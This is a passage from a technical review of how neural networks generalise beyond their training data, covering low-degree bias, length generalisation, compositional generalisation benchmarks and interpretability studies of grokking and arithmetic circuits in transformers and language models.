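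The preference for the lowest degree can also disappear. In one transformer variant, each position could use only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, and the network received no separate information about position. On the frozen-bit example, with the two relevant bits placed first among 16, this transformer learned about 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. On unseen inputs this equals −0.1x₂, which has the right sign but is far too small. For most other placements of the two bits, it learned the lowest-degree function. In a separate test on the product of four bits with one frozen, an ordinary transformer almost recovered the true function when the input contained no other bits, but failed to do so when the input included a few irrelevant ones.

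### When inputs take more than two values

The theory is less reliable when the inputs are not bits. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) prove that random features models still learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, for any real-valued inputs, if their random weights are small enough. With weights of the usual size, they may not. One such model learned 0.4x₁ + 0.6 when the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training. The bias toward low degree returns if the inputs are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, of which 1 and −1 are the simplest case.

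Pushkin and colleagues also trained a transformer to multiply two numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, when at least one of them was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a moderate learning rate, the transformer instead came very close to

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4. Working out its values on the four unseen pairs gives a surprise.

| x₁, x₂ | True product | Lowest-degree fit | Transformer's function |
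|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

On all nine possible pairs, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs. Since 1 is the largest value allowed, the smaller input equals the product whenever one of the inputs is 1. The transformer had therefore found a very short rule that fit all the training pairs but wasn't multiplication, so it got three of the four unseen pairs wrong.

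### Was the answer there to find?

This example supports the general objection that the training data in a structured holdout may not determine the answers in the gap. In the addition experiment, addition is only one of many functions that fit the training set perfectly, and a network that learns another has a different inductive bias. Abbe and colleagues accept this and say that no algorithm can be expected to do well on unseen regions without some incentive.

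The holes still matter despite this objection. Anyone who wants to use a network far from its training data needs to know whether its bias matches the task, and a hole shows that it doesn't. But a hole alone doesn't show whether the network has a wrong rule or no rule. To find out, we have to examine the wrong answers, as with the transformer that returned the smaller number.

A test is fairest when the data determine the missing answers. Gray's cellular-automaton experiment met this condition because later steps revealed the hidden table entry. The addition experiment included nothing that revealed the missing answers.

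In Raven's matrices, a grid of pictures follows certain rules and the solver has to supply the last picture. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) removed some rules from the training puzzles. With one rule removed, a sequence model got 93 per cent right on the rules it had trained on and 47 per cent on rules it had not. With two removed, it got 93 and 31 per cent. Lack of information is a weak explanation for these gaps, because the complete rows in each puzzle show how the unfamiliar rule works.

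### Length as a missing region

Training on short inputs and testing on longer ones is also a structured holdout. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an n-digit addition problem as a list of n pairs of digits. A five-digit problem is a ten-digit problem whose upper five pairs are all zeros. Training on five digits freezes those pairs, just as the earlier example froze x₁, so it provides no evidence of how they affect the answer. The paper proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this situation. To succeed, a learner needs a bias, such as the assumption that every column works in the same way.

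A bias toward low-degree functions can cause very large errors on parity, the product of all the bits in a string. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s in a string as its length and train only on strings with at most r of them. Some function of degree r or less always fits such data, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 was the simplest case, with two bits and r = 1. For 15 bits and r = 6, their theorem shows that the lowest-degree fit has a squared error above nine million, although the correct answers are all 1 or −1. When they trained an ordinary network on 15-bit parity, it learned less of the full product and more of the products of fewer bits as they lowered r.

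In transformers, the trouble often starts with how position is encoded. Attention alone doesn't account for order, so designers usually add information about each symbol's position. One method learns a separate code for every position. If training stops at position 20, the code for position 21 is never trained. He and Wu's account of length in terms of unseen coordinate values covers this case. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified form of attention in which only positions matter, and found that the learned weight between two positions beyond the training length stays at zero, so the model ignores those inputs.

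Another method encodes the distance between two symbols instead. A weight learned for "one place to the left" then works anywhere in the sequence. In the simplified model, this method succeeds on longer inputs if and only if every distance the task needs appeared in training.

Ordinary addition fails that condition because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. They are four symbols apart in 123 + 456 and six apart in 12345 + 67890. The length of the written problem also doesn't track the number of columns, since 1 + 1234 has fewer symbols than 123 + 123 but more columns. Chen and colleagues designed a code that compares each digit's distance from markers such as the plus sign. Transformers with this code learned four-digit addition and, after long training, solved problems with just one more digit almost perfectly, while those with plain distances failed.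 The new code also extended success at copying strings from five symbols to ten.

A few long examples in the training data can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their theorem, because even a few five-digit sums among three-digit ones rule out functions that ignore the later digits. A model can therefore be said to "generalise in length" only if its training data contained no long examples, which is hard to guarantee for a pretrained language model.

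### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

On some tasks, transformers can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on without special help. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer will probably generalise in this way if one short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to calculations that transformers can learn easily.

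The known cases fit fairly well. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string of distinct symbols as tasks that carry over to longer inputs. Addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols do not carry over, and they have no known RASP-L program. If all the symbols in a string differ, a network can copy it by finding the last symbol it copied in the input and writing the one that follows, but a repeated symbol leaves several places to continue from.

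The conjecture says that transformers favour simple solutions, meaning those with short programs in RASP-L, a transformer-like language. It competes with the lowest-degree theory, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* gives a case where transformers followed the RASP-L prediction instead. The target was 1 only if every bit had a certain value. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case because the target uses every bit of the input, and that transformers return to the low-degree solution once there are enough irrelevant bits. Their experiments support this for the examples they tried.

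*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a different doubt about the conjecture. A short program proves that a transformer could do the task, but the task may still be hard to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many calculations together and may never isolate the right one. So far the conjecture seems useful as a guide but not reliable in every case.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* got transformers trained from scratch to extend both addition and parity to much longer inputs by rewriting the problems so that a short program could solve them. For addition, one such change is to add index hints, extra symbols that mark each digit's place so that the network can match columns. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers still struggle to extend binary addition without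 these hints.

Looped transformers change the network rather than the notation, applying the same layers repeatedly so that longer problems can have more steps. This suits addition and parity, which have no known RASP-L program but can be solved by repeating a short one. In the 2024 work, looped models extended to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested. Training tied the number of repetitions to the problem, so the designers had already built in the fact that the task consists of repeating one step. The 2026 work examines how such a model can learn when to stop. It trains models on lengths below 20 and tests them on lengths up to 60.

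### Giving the model the rule

One can put the rule in the question so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Hu and colleagues call their version of this rule-following fine-tuning. Each training question includes a short program for adding numbers digit by digit. The model has to quote each line as it uses it and write down how the variables change.

They trained GPT-3.5-turbo in this way on 100 sums of one to five digits. It added twelve-digit numbers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, over 40 percentage points higher than with a scratchpad. Llama-2-7B, trained on far more examples, reached 91 per cent on nine-digit numbers. Most of the remaining errors were slips in simple operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one, but the choice of the next line was always right.

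This is good evidence that language models can apply a stated rule to longer inputs than they were trained on, but not that they can discover a rule. GPT-3.5's earlier training had also included long sums, since it got 46 per cent of fifteen-digit sums right when it answered directly. When Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, quoting the program at each step mattered most. Omitting the program from the question made little difference as long as the model still recited it, so the model could evidently learn the program from the worked examples.

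The method needs a hand-written program and separate training for each task. Hu, Kang and colleagues tried to make the skill transfer between tasks in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025). They first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, to follow rules on 76 tasks at lengths of 1 to 15. They then trained the models on each of 12 new tasks at lengths of 1 to 5 and tested them at lengths up to 30. The larger model lost very little accuracy even at 30, and the smaller one declined slowly. Models without the first stage got much worse on many of the tasks.

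Many of the failures came from loops that the models ended too early or never ended. The first stage of training made both mistakes rarer, which suggests that the ability to keep count was part of what transferred. That stage had included loops of up to 15 steps, so the increase from 5 to 30 overstates how far the models had to extrapolate, but they had still never been trained on a loop of 30. On the one task tested, the advantage also remained when plain English replaced the program.

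The largest extension in length comes from *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), which used Mamba models. These models keep a fixed-size memory of a sequence instead of attending to every earlier symbol. After training on multiplications in which the first number had at most ten digits, they kept high accuracy up to 1,000 digits by writing out intermediate steps and repeatedly calling an external tool. In tests on addition, where the training examples imitated the school method, models without written steps, without the tool, or with only a single round of tool use had little or no success on longer problems. The designers had supplied both the procedure and the means of carrying it out, so the models had to learn to execute a known method reliably rather than discover one.

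## How many combinations must training cover before the rest follow?

No fixed share of the combinations is enough for every task. In one experiment, networks handled nearly 17 million inputs after training on about one in 4,000 of them. In another, networks trained on two thirds of the combinations still failed on the rest. The outcome depends much more on what the training combinations reveal about each part than on the number of examples of each combination.

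If an input has k attributes with n possible values each, there are n^k combinations. Ten attributes with ten values each give 10 billion combinations but only 100 values, so a training set can easily include every value but never every combination. Compositional generalisation means answering correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

Two language benchmarks made the problem well known. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced one of them, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did well when the commands were split randomly between training and test sets. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they almost always got commands like "jump twice" wrong.

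CFQ, a benchmark that Daniel Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests how well a model turns questions, many of them about films, into database queries. A program generates the questions from a set of rules and records which rules it combined. This let the designers keep each rule about equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible. With about 100,000 training examples, a transformer's accuracy fell from over 98 per cent on a random split to under 20 per cent when the combinations differed strongly between training and test.

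Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *-CFQ* with training sets of 10,000 to nearly 900,000 examples. More data kept reducing the errors, but even a moderate difference between the combinations in the training and test sets left about ten times as many errors as a random split. They held the model's size and the number of training steps fixed, so a larger model might have narrowed the gap. New ways of building sentences caused more errors than new words did, although the new words added far more possible questions.

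### A task built from nested parts

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed an artificial task for which one can calculate how many examples a network needs. This is the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its label:

1. Pick one of n_c labels.
2. Replace the label with one of its m expansions, each a string of s symbols.
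3. Replace each of those symbols with one of its own m expansions, and repeat until there have been L levels of expansion.

The learner has to recover the label from the final string, which has s^L symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues choose the expansions at random for each task and then keep them fixed. No string of s symbols is an expansion of two different symbols, so the label is never ambiguous. Swapping one of a symbol's m expansions for another never changes the label.

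With binary branching (s = 2), three levels and m = n_c = 8, the label expands into two symbols, then four, then eight, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among eight options. With eight possible labels, there are 8 × 8^7 = 16,777,216 inputs. If each level also has eight symbols, every possible string of eight symbols is a valid input. Each level then has 64 possible pairs of symbols, and each pair belongs to one of eight parents. The whole rule therefore fits in three tables of 64 entries, and finding a label takes seven lookups.

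Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on random samples of the inputs. They recorded the smallest training set that brought the error on new inputs below a tenth of the error from guessing. Across the tasks they tried, this was close to

P* = n_c × m^L,

which here gives 8 × 8^3 = 4,096 examples, or 0.02 per cent of the inputs. A fourth level would multiply the number of examples by only 8, to 32,768, but the number of inputs by nearly 17 million.

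Comparing whole strings wouldn't work with so few examples. In a random sample of 4,096, the closest string to a new one typically differs from it in three of the eight symbols, so copying its label would be right only slightly more often than guessing. But each of the 64 pairs appears about 64 times at each position, so even a string that wasn't in the sample is made of pairs that were.

### Why the threshold falls at n_c·m^L

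The networks never receive the tables, so they must learn from the labels alone which pairs are interchangeable. They can do this because each pair is more common under some labels than others, and this pattern is the same for interchangeable pairs.

Three choices lead from the label to the first two symbols of a string, so each label has 8^3 = 512 routes to that position. These routes are spread over 64 possible pairs, an average of eight per pair. Because the tables are random, the actual number varies by roughly √8, or 35 per cent of the average, and this variation is the signal a network has to detect.

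The training set adds random noise to it. There are 8 × 64 = 512 possible combinations of a label and a first pair, so 4,096 examples contain about eight of each. A count of eight has a random error of about √8, which is again 35 per cent. With far fewer examples the noise hides the pattern, and with more the pattern stands out. If v is the number of symbols at each level, setting the two equal gives

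P / (n_c × m × v) = m^L / (m × v),

and therefore P = n_c × m^L.

Once a network treats interchangeable pairs alike, a string of eight symbols is effectively a string of four, and the same step can shorten it again. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by swapping interchangeable pairs in the input and measuring how much the activity of the inner layers changed. The layers stopped responding to the swaps at the same training-set size where the test error fell.

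They also removed the signal by choosing tables in which every pair is equally common under every label. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of all inputs, especially with more than two symbols. With two symbols, two labels and two expansions, this version of the task is parity, which gradient descent fails to learn for the same reason.

The threshold is specific to this way of learning. The three tables could express about 2^490 different rules, and each example's label provides at most three bits, so about 160 examples could in principle be enough to determine the rule. Cagnetta and colleagues also calculate that a method which groups pairs by their full pattern of labels would need √n_c × m^L examples rather than n_c × m^L.

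Shallow networks do much worse: those with a single hidden layer needed a roughly constant share of all the inputs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. The hidden layer can detect that a pair is linked to a label, but this doesn't help, probably because there is no further layer to combine the shortened pairs. Depth alone isn't enough, since deep networks failed in the same way when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a regime that barely changes their inner layers.

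For CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 images if we assume three levels and 5 to 15 expansions per symbol. Modern networks need a similar number, but this agreement is weak support because nobody has measured how many levels or expansions a photograph has. The experiments show that a small sample can be enough, but they used random test inputs, so they don't show what happens when training omits particular combinations.

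### More combinations or more images?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) withheld particular combinations from training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to name two attributes of an image, such as an object's colour and shape. In the basic test, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in training with two of the other attribute's three values, so training covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy typically fell by 27 to 95 per cent, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

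Training on more combinations largely removed the problem:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | no better than guessing |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| over 75% | above 90% on most datasets |

Four times as many images of the same combinations, by contrast, still left drops of 60 to 80 per cent. No number of these images could have solved the problem, because each value appeared with only one partner. If every red object is a square and every square is red, for example, the images can't show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. The result shows that more images can't replace missing information, but it doesn't settle whether they help when the combinations do separate the attributes.

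Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models to draw one of four shapes in one of eight colours, using 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations. They kept the total number of images at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000, so covering more combinations meant fewer images of each. The models drew the missing combinations more accurately when training covered more combinations, while more images per combination brought no consistent gain. With 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the models drew every missing combination correctly.

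Sethi and colleagues then varied the number of shapes and colours, with about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy depended on how many colours each shape appeared with in training:

| Colours per shape in training (average) | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

This helps explain why no fixed percentage works. If training covers a quarter of the combinations, each shape appears in two colours when there are eight colours, but in four when there are sixteen. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar pattern in robots that learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Training always covered one third of the commands. Success on the others was 85 per cent with a vocabulary of 6 × 6 × 5 words, but only 29 per cent with 4 × 4 × 3. Each verb appeared in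 about ten training commands in the larger vocabulary and four in the smaller one. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands overall, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the total or the number per verb explains the difference.

Training on more combinations did not help with every pair of skills. When Sethi and colleagues asked for images with a given number of objects of a given shape, accuracy on shape stayed near 10 per cent even with three quarters of the combinations in training. Most of these images contained touching objects, which the scoring program merges into one. The models may therefore have had more trouble with spacing than with combining shape and number.

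Covering more combinations is also different from going beyond the range of a single attribute. Models trained to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels succeeded up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Training on eight times as many images made no clear difference in such tests of size, position, rotation or number. A model about 14 times larger did better on average for position and number, but not for size or rotation.

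### When attributes add up

Two or more partners per value can be enough if a network represents attributes in a suitable way. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector. The representation is linear in the relevant sense if the vector for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square", and likewise for every other combination. Then

blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle,

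so three combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with two attributes and a perfectly linear representation whose vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn to recognise all the others. For k attributes with n values each, 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen combinations suffice. With ten attributes of ten values, that is 91 out of 10 billion.

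The training combinations must be connected through shared values, however. Suppose training pairs warm colours only with round shapes and cold colours only with angular ones. Adding the same vector to every warm colour and subtracting it from every round shape would leave all the training combinations unchanged but alter the vector for a red square. The data therefore don't determine the vectors for such new combinations, much as Kripke's examples didn't determine whether the rule was plus or quus. Training with only one partner per value is the extreme case, since no two training combinations then share a value.

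*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that this structure emerged as training covered more combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network can't generalize to unseen combinations without it. The proof covers attributes with two values each and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on top of a fixed image network. The classifier must be right on every combination, and must assign the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. One kind of permitted set contains just over half of all combinations. Another contains a starting combination and those that differ from it in a single attribute, which makes only k + 1 combinations for k attributes.

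Under these conditions, each image's vector must be the sum of one vector per attribute, and the directions for different attributes must be orthogonal (at right angles). Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between, say, red and blue images. For the predicted colour not to depend on which shapes were in the training set, changing an image's shape must move its vector parallel to that boundary, and so at right angles to the direction that separates the colours.

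The proof depends heavily on the demand for identical probabilities. It wouldn't apply to a network that named every combination correctly but whose confidence shifted a little with the training set. The authors call this condition an idealisation, so "requires" in the title applies to a stricter kind of success than most tests measure.

Existing image models partly represent images as sums of attribute vectors. Uselis and colleagues examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of attribute vectors explained 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more linear representations also did better on unseen combinations,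 though this correlation doesn't show that linearity was the cause.

A bias towards adding up each attribute's separate contribution is right for naming attributes, because the name of the colour doesn't depend on the shape. It can be wrong when attributes interact, as in the product x₁x₂. The lowest-degree fit there, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is also a sum, and it fails on the missing combination.

### Where larger scale helps

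The best evidence for scale comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. In their main experiments, each task is a small network formed by adding up the weights of a few modules from a larger set. The learner receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce that network's output. Plain fully connected networks did better on new combinations when they trained on more tasks and, given enough data, when they were larger. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

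There is good reason to expect that larger networks won't simply memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a plain network can approximate all the tasks using a number of units proportional to the number of modules. The number of tasks to memorise grows much faster, so a bias towards simple functions should increasingly favour the general solution. However, they don't prove that gradient descent will find that solution.

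Their networks also had to meet the conditions that matter for images. Leaving a module out of training, or combining some modules only with each other, interfered with generalisation. It also dropped noticeably when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. The form of the task description mattered less. When it consisted only of worked examples, a linear method could not identify the modules from the description but could from the network's third layer. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers often lacked this information, even when the description listed the modules directly.

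Scale helped much less in a study of more than 5,000 image networks. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) varied how many attributes a test image shared with the most similar training image, while keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed. Nearly every network was perfect when all the attributes matched, and none performed well on entirely new values. In between, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes. On two datasets, most networks were close to 100 per cent accurate when every test image shared at least two attributes with a training image, but did poorly when some shared only one.

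This is good evidence that the networks relied on similar cases, because a rule that identifies each attribute separately would not depend on how many others matched. Training for up to 240 times more steps did not change this result. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues found the opposite in 2025, but they left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the networks themselves. Retraining may have damaged a useful representation, though neither group tested this directly.

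How a language model is taught a task can also matter as much as its size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which models translated sentences into formal expressions. After further training on the task, larger models were no better than smaller ones at new combinations, and were sometimes worse. When the examples were placed in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but not as well as smaller models that had received further training. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

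In Camposampiero and colleagues' tests, changing the network's design mattered more than scale. Giving each attribute its own network worked best overall but required four to seven times as many weights. Separating only the first layer added at most 16 per cent to the weights and raised average accuracy by 23 percentage points over an ordinary network. On a dataset based on Raven's matrices, accuracy rose from 11 to 66 per cent. But the designers had to know which attributes to separate, and the training images needed a label for each attribute.

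## Can the inside of a network show that it computes a rule?

It can for some small networks. Researchers have worked out how a few of them add, in enough detail to replace most of a layer's units with formulas without losing any accuracy. In language models, researchers have found orderly representations of numbers and sentences, but nobody has yet traced a complete procedure that would give the right answer on every input.

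### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around like a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They used a random 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training, about 3,830 pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 41 comes just before 42.

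The networks quickly got every training pair right, but their accuracy on the other pairs, the test set, stayed low for thousands of epochs. It then climbed to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. This is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. Memorisation can't explain the final score, because even a network that had memorised its training pairs and applied the rule a + b = b + a could answer only about 30 per cent of the test pairs.

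The jump depends on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or something similar, and they took much longer to grok when it was weak. With a large enough training set, training and test error fell together, with no delay.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, use a task whose rule is easy to see in the weights to show why weight decay helps. The input is a string of 30 bits, and the answer is the parity of the first three. They trained on 1,200 strings out of about a billion. At first the network memorised, using large weights on all 30 bits. Weight decay then gradually removed the weights on the 27 irrelevant bits, and test accuracy jumped once the last of them was gone. With too little weight decay the network only memorises, with more it goes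 straight to the general solution, and with too much it learns nothing.

### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what their main network had learned. It gives each number a an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then performs three steps:

1. The first layer turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
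3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

An example is 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is the point at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. In step 3, the answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

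With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this margin by using five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that was one too high would score about −2.

The evidence for this circuit is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. When they removed the five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than guessing, but its performance improved slightly when they kept only those frequencies.

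The circuit is also very small. Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers on a circle in advance and found that five units with 20 weights were then enough to add perfectly modulo 67. The same kind of circuit works for multiplication. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo a prime has the same circular structure. For example, the numbers from 1 to 112 form a cycle under multiplication modulo 113. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images also groks, and that it also relies on periodic features and trigonometric identities.

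Once they knew which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and did not use these frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the circuit that computes the rule grew steadily, although test performance hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped.

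### Clocks, pizzas and other circuits

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and show that it is not the only one. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention makes that possible. When the researchers made attention independent of the input, networks still learned to add modulo 59, but by a different method.

The second method, the pizza, uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the ordinary clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 and the midpoint of 0 and 1 both lie on the line at 15 degrees, which corresponds to the answer 1. The network only has to find which line, or slice, the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values instead of products.

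The pizza method cannot tell one pair of opposite numbers from another. The midpoint of every such pair is the exact centre, where all the lines cross, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look identical although the answers are 8 and 10. When the modulus is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give only a faint signal. Networks compensate by using several circles, each weak on different pairs. One network got 33 per cent of pairs right with a single circle and 91 per cent with three.

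This weakness also lets an observer tell the two methods apart. On a single circle, the pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores. The clock formula explained 75 per cent. Without a rival to compare it with, the wrong formula could have passed for a decent explanation.

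Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks work for later study. So one can infer very little about a network's circuit from a perfect score on modular addition, and finding a clock in one network is weak evidence that another uses one.

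### Is the clock really a rule?

Hu and colleagues doubt that grokking produces rules that hold for all inputs. They repeated Zhong and colleagues' modulo-59 setting with a square of inputs withheld from training. Test accuracy rose late in training but stayed well below training accuracy. They conclude that even a grokked algorithm depends on similar cases in the training data.

The numbers are arbitrary symbols at the start of training, so numbers close in value are no more similar to the network than any others. The withheld square covered sums of two numbers from 21 to 37. Multiplying every number by 7 modulo 59 turns 21, 22 and 23 into 29, 36 and 43, and every correct sum remains correct. An untrained network can't tell the two versions apart, so withholding the scattered numbers would be exactly as hard for it as withholding the solid square. A lack of nearby numbers, in the ordinary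 sense, therefore can't explain why the networks failed. They lacked any example that combined two of those 17 symbols, which makes the test closer to withholding combinations of shape and colour.

The failure is still evidence that the networks Hu and colleagues trained had no complete clock. Each of the 17 numbers appeared in 84 training pairs with numbers outside the group, and a clock that had placed all 17 at the right angles would also have added them to each other correctly. The failure doesn't show the same about Nanda and colleagues' network, which was trained on a random split. Examining the inside of the failed networks would show why they failed. If the 17 numbers sit at the wrong angles, there was no complete clock. If they sit at the right angles and the errors follow the difference a − b, the fault is probably a weak pizza.

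The other doubt, which Gray mentions only in passing, is that the circuit might itself be a kind of interpolation. This doubt has some merit, because once the numbers lie on a circle, pairs in similar positions have similar sums. A method that blended the answers to nearby pairs could therefore fill many gaps in the table.

Comparing raw symbols, though, fails for modular addition much as it does for parity. Suppose a learner knows the whole addition table modulo 113 except for one pair, (a, b), and lets every other pair vote for its own answer. Pairs that share a number with (a, b) in the same position get at least as much weight as pairs that share none. The right answer gets 112 votes, all from pairs that share none, because changing only one of the numbers always changes the sum. Every wrong answer gets 111 such votes and two more from pairs that share a number, so the right answer always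 comes last.

So the network's answers depend on the circles, which it had to learn in training. A critic can reply that the network still interpolates once it has them, and Gray's definition of interpolation includes similarity in learned codes. One could test this by giving a similarity baseline the network's circles and the same 3,830 training pairs, then comparing the baseline with the network where training pairs are sparse. Interpolation should be less accurate there, whereas the trigonometric identities hold for every pair. A network that had a clock and filled in Hu and colleagues' square would largely answer both doubts.

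### Arithmetic inside language models

Something similar to the clock appears in models that were trained on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights on sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 circle gives the last digit. For 42 + 57, the digits 2 and 7 sit at 72 and 252 degrees, which add up to 324 degrees, the position of 9. The period-100 circle and the line give the approximate size of the answer.

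To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, such as 13 + 57, and replaced its internal vector for 13 with the helix formula's vector for 42. They then measured how much the score of the new answer, 99, rose. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, the average rise was 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector for the new number and 3.1 for a polynomial formula. GPT-J's middle layers build a helix for the sum, and its later layers use that helix to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models use the clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one.

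Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 units per layer were enough for nearly all of the models' arithmetic, and that most of these units responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to simple properties such as the first number being even. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and regard it as something between memorisation and an algorithm.

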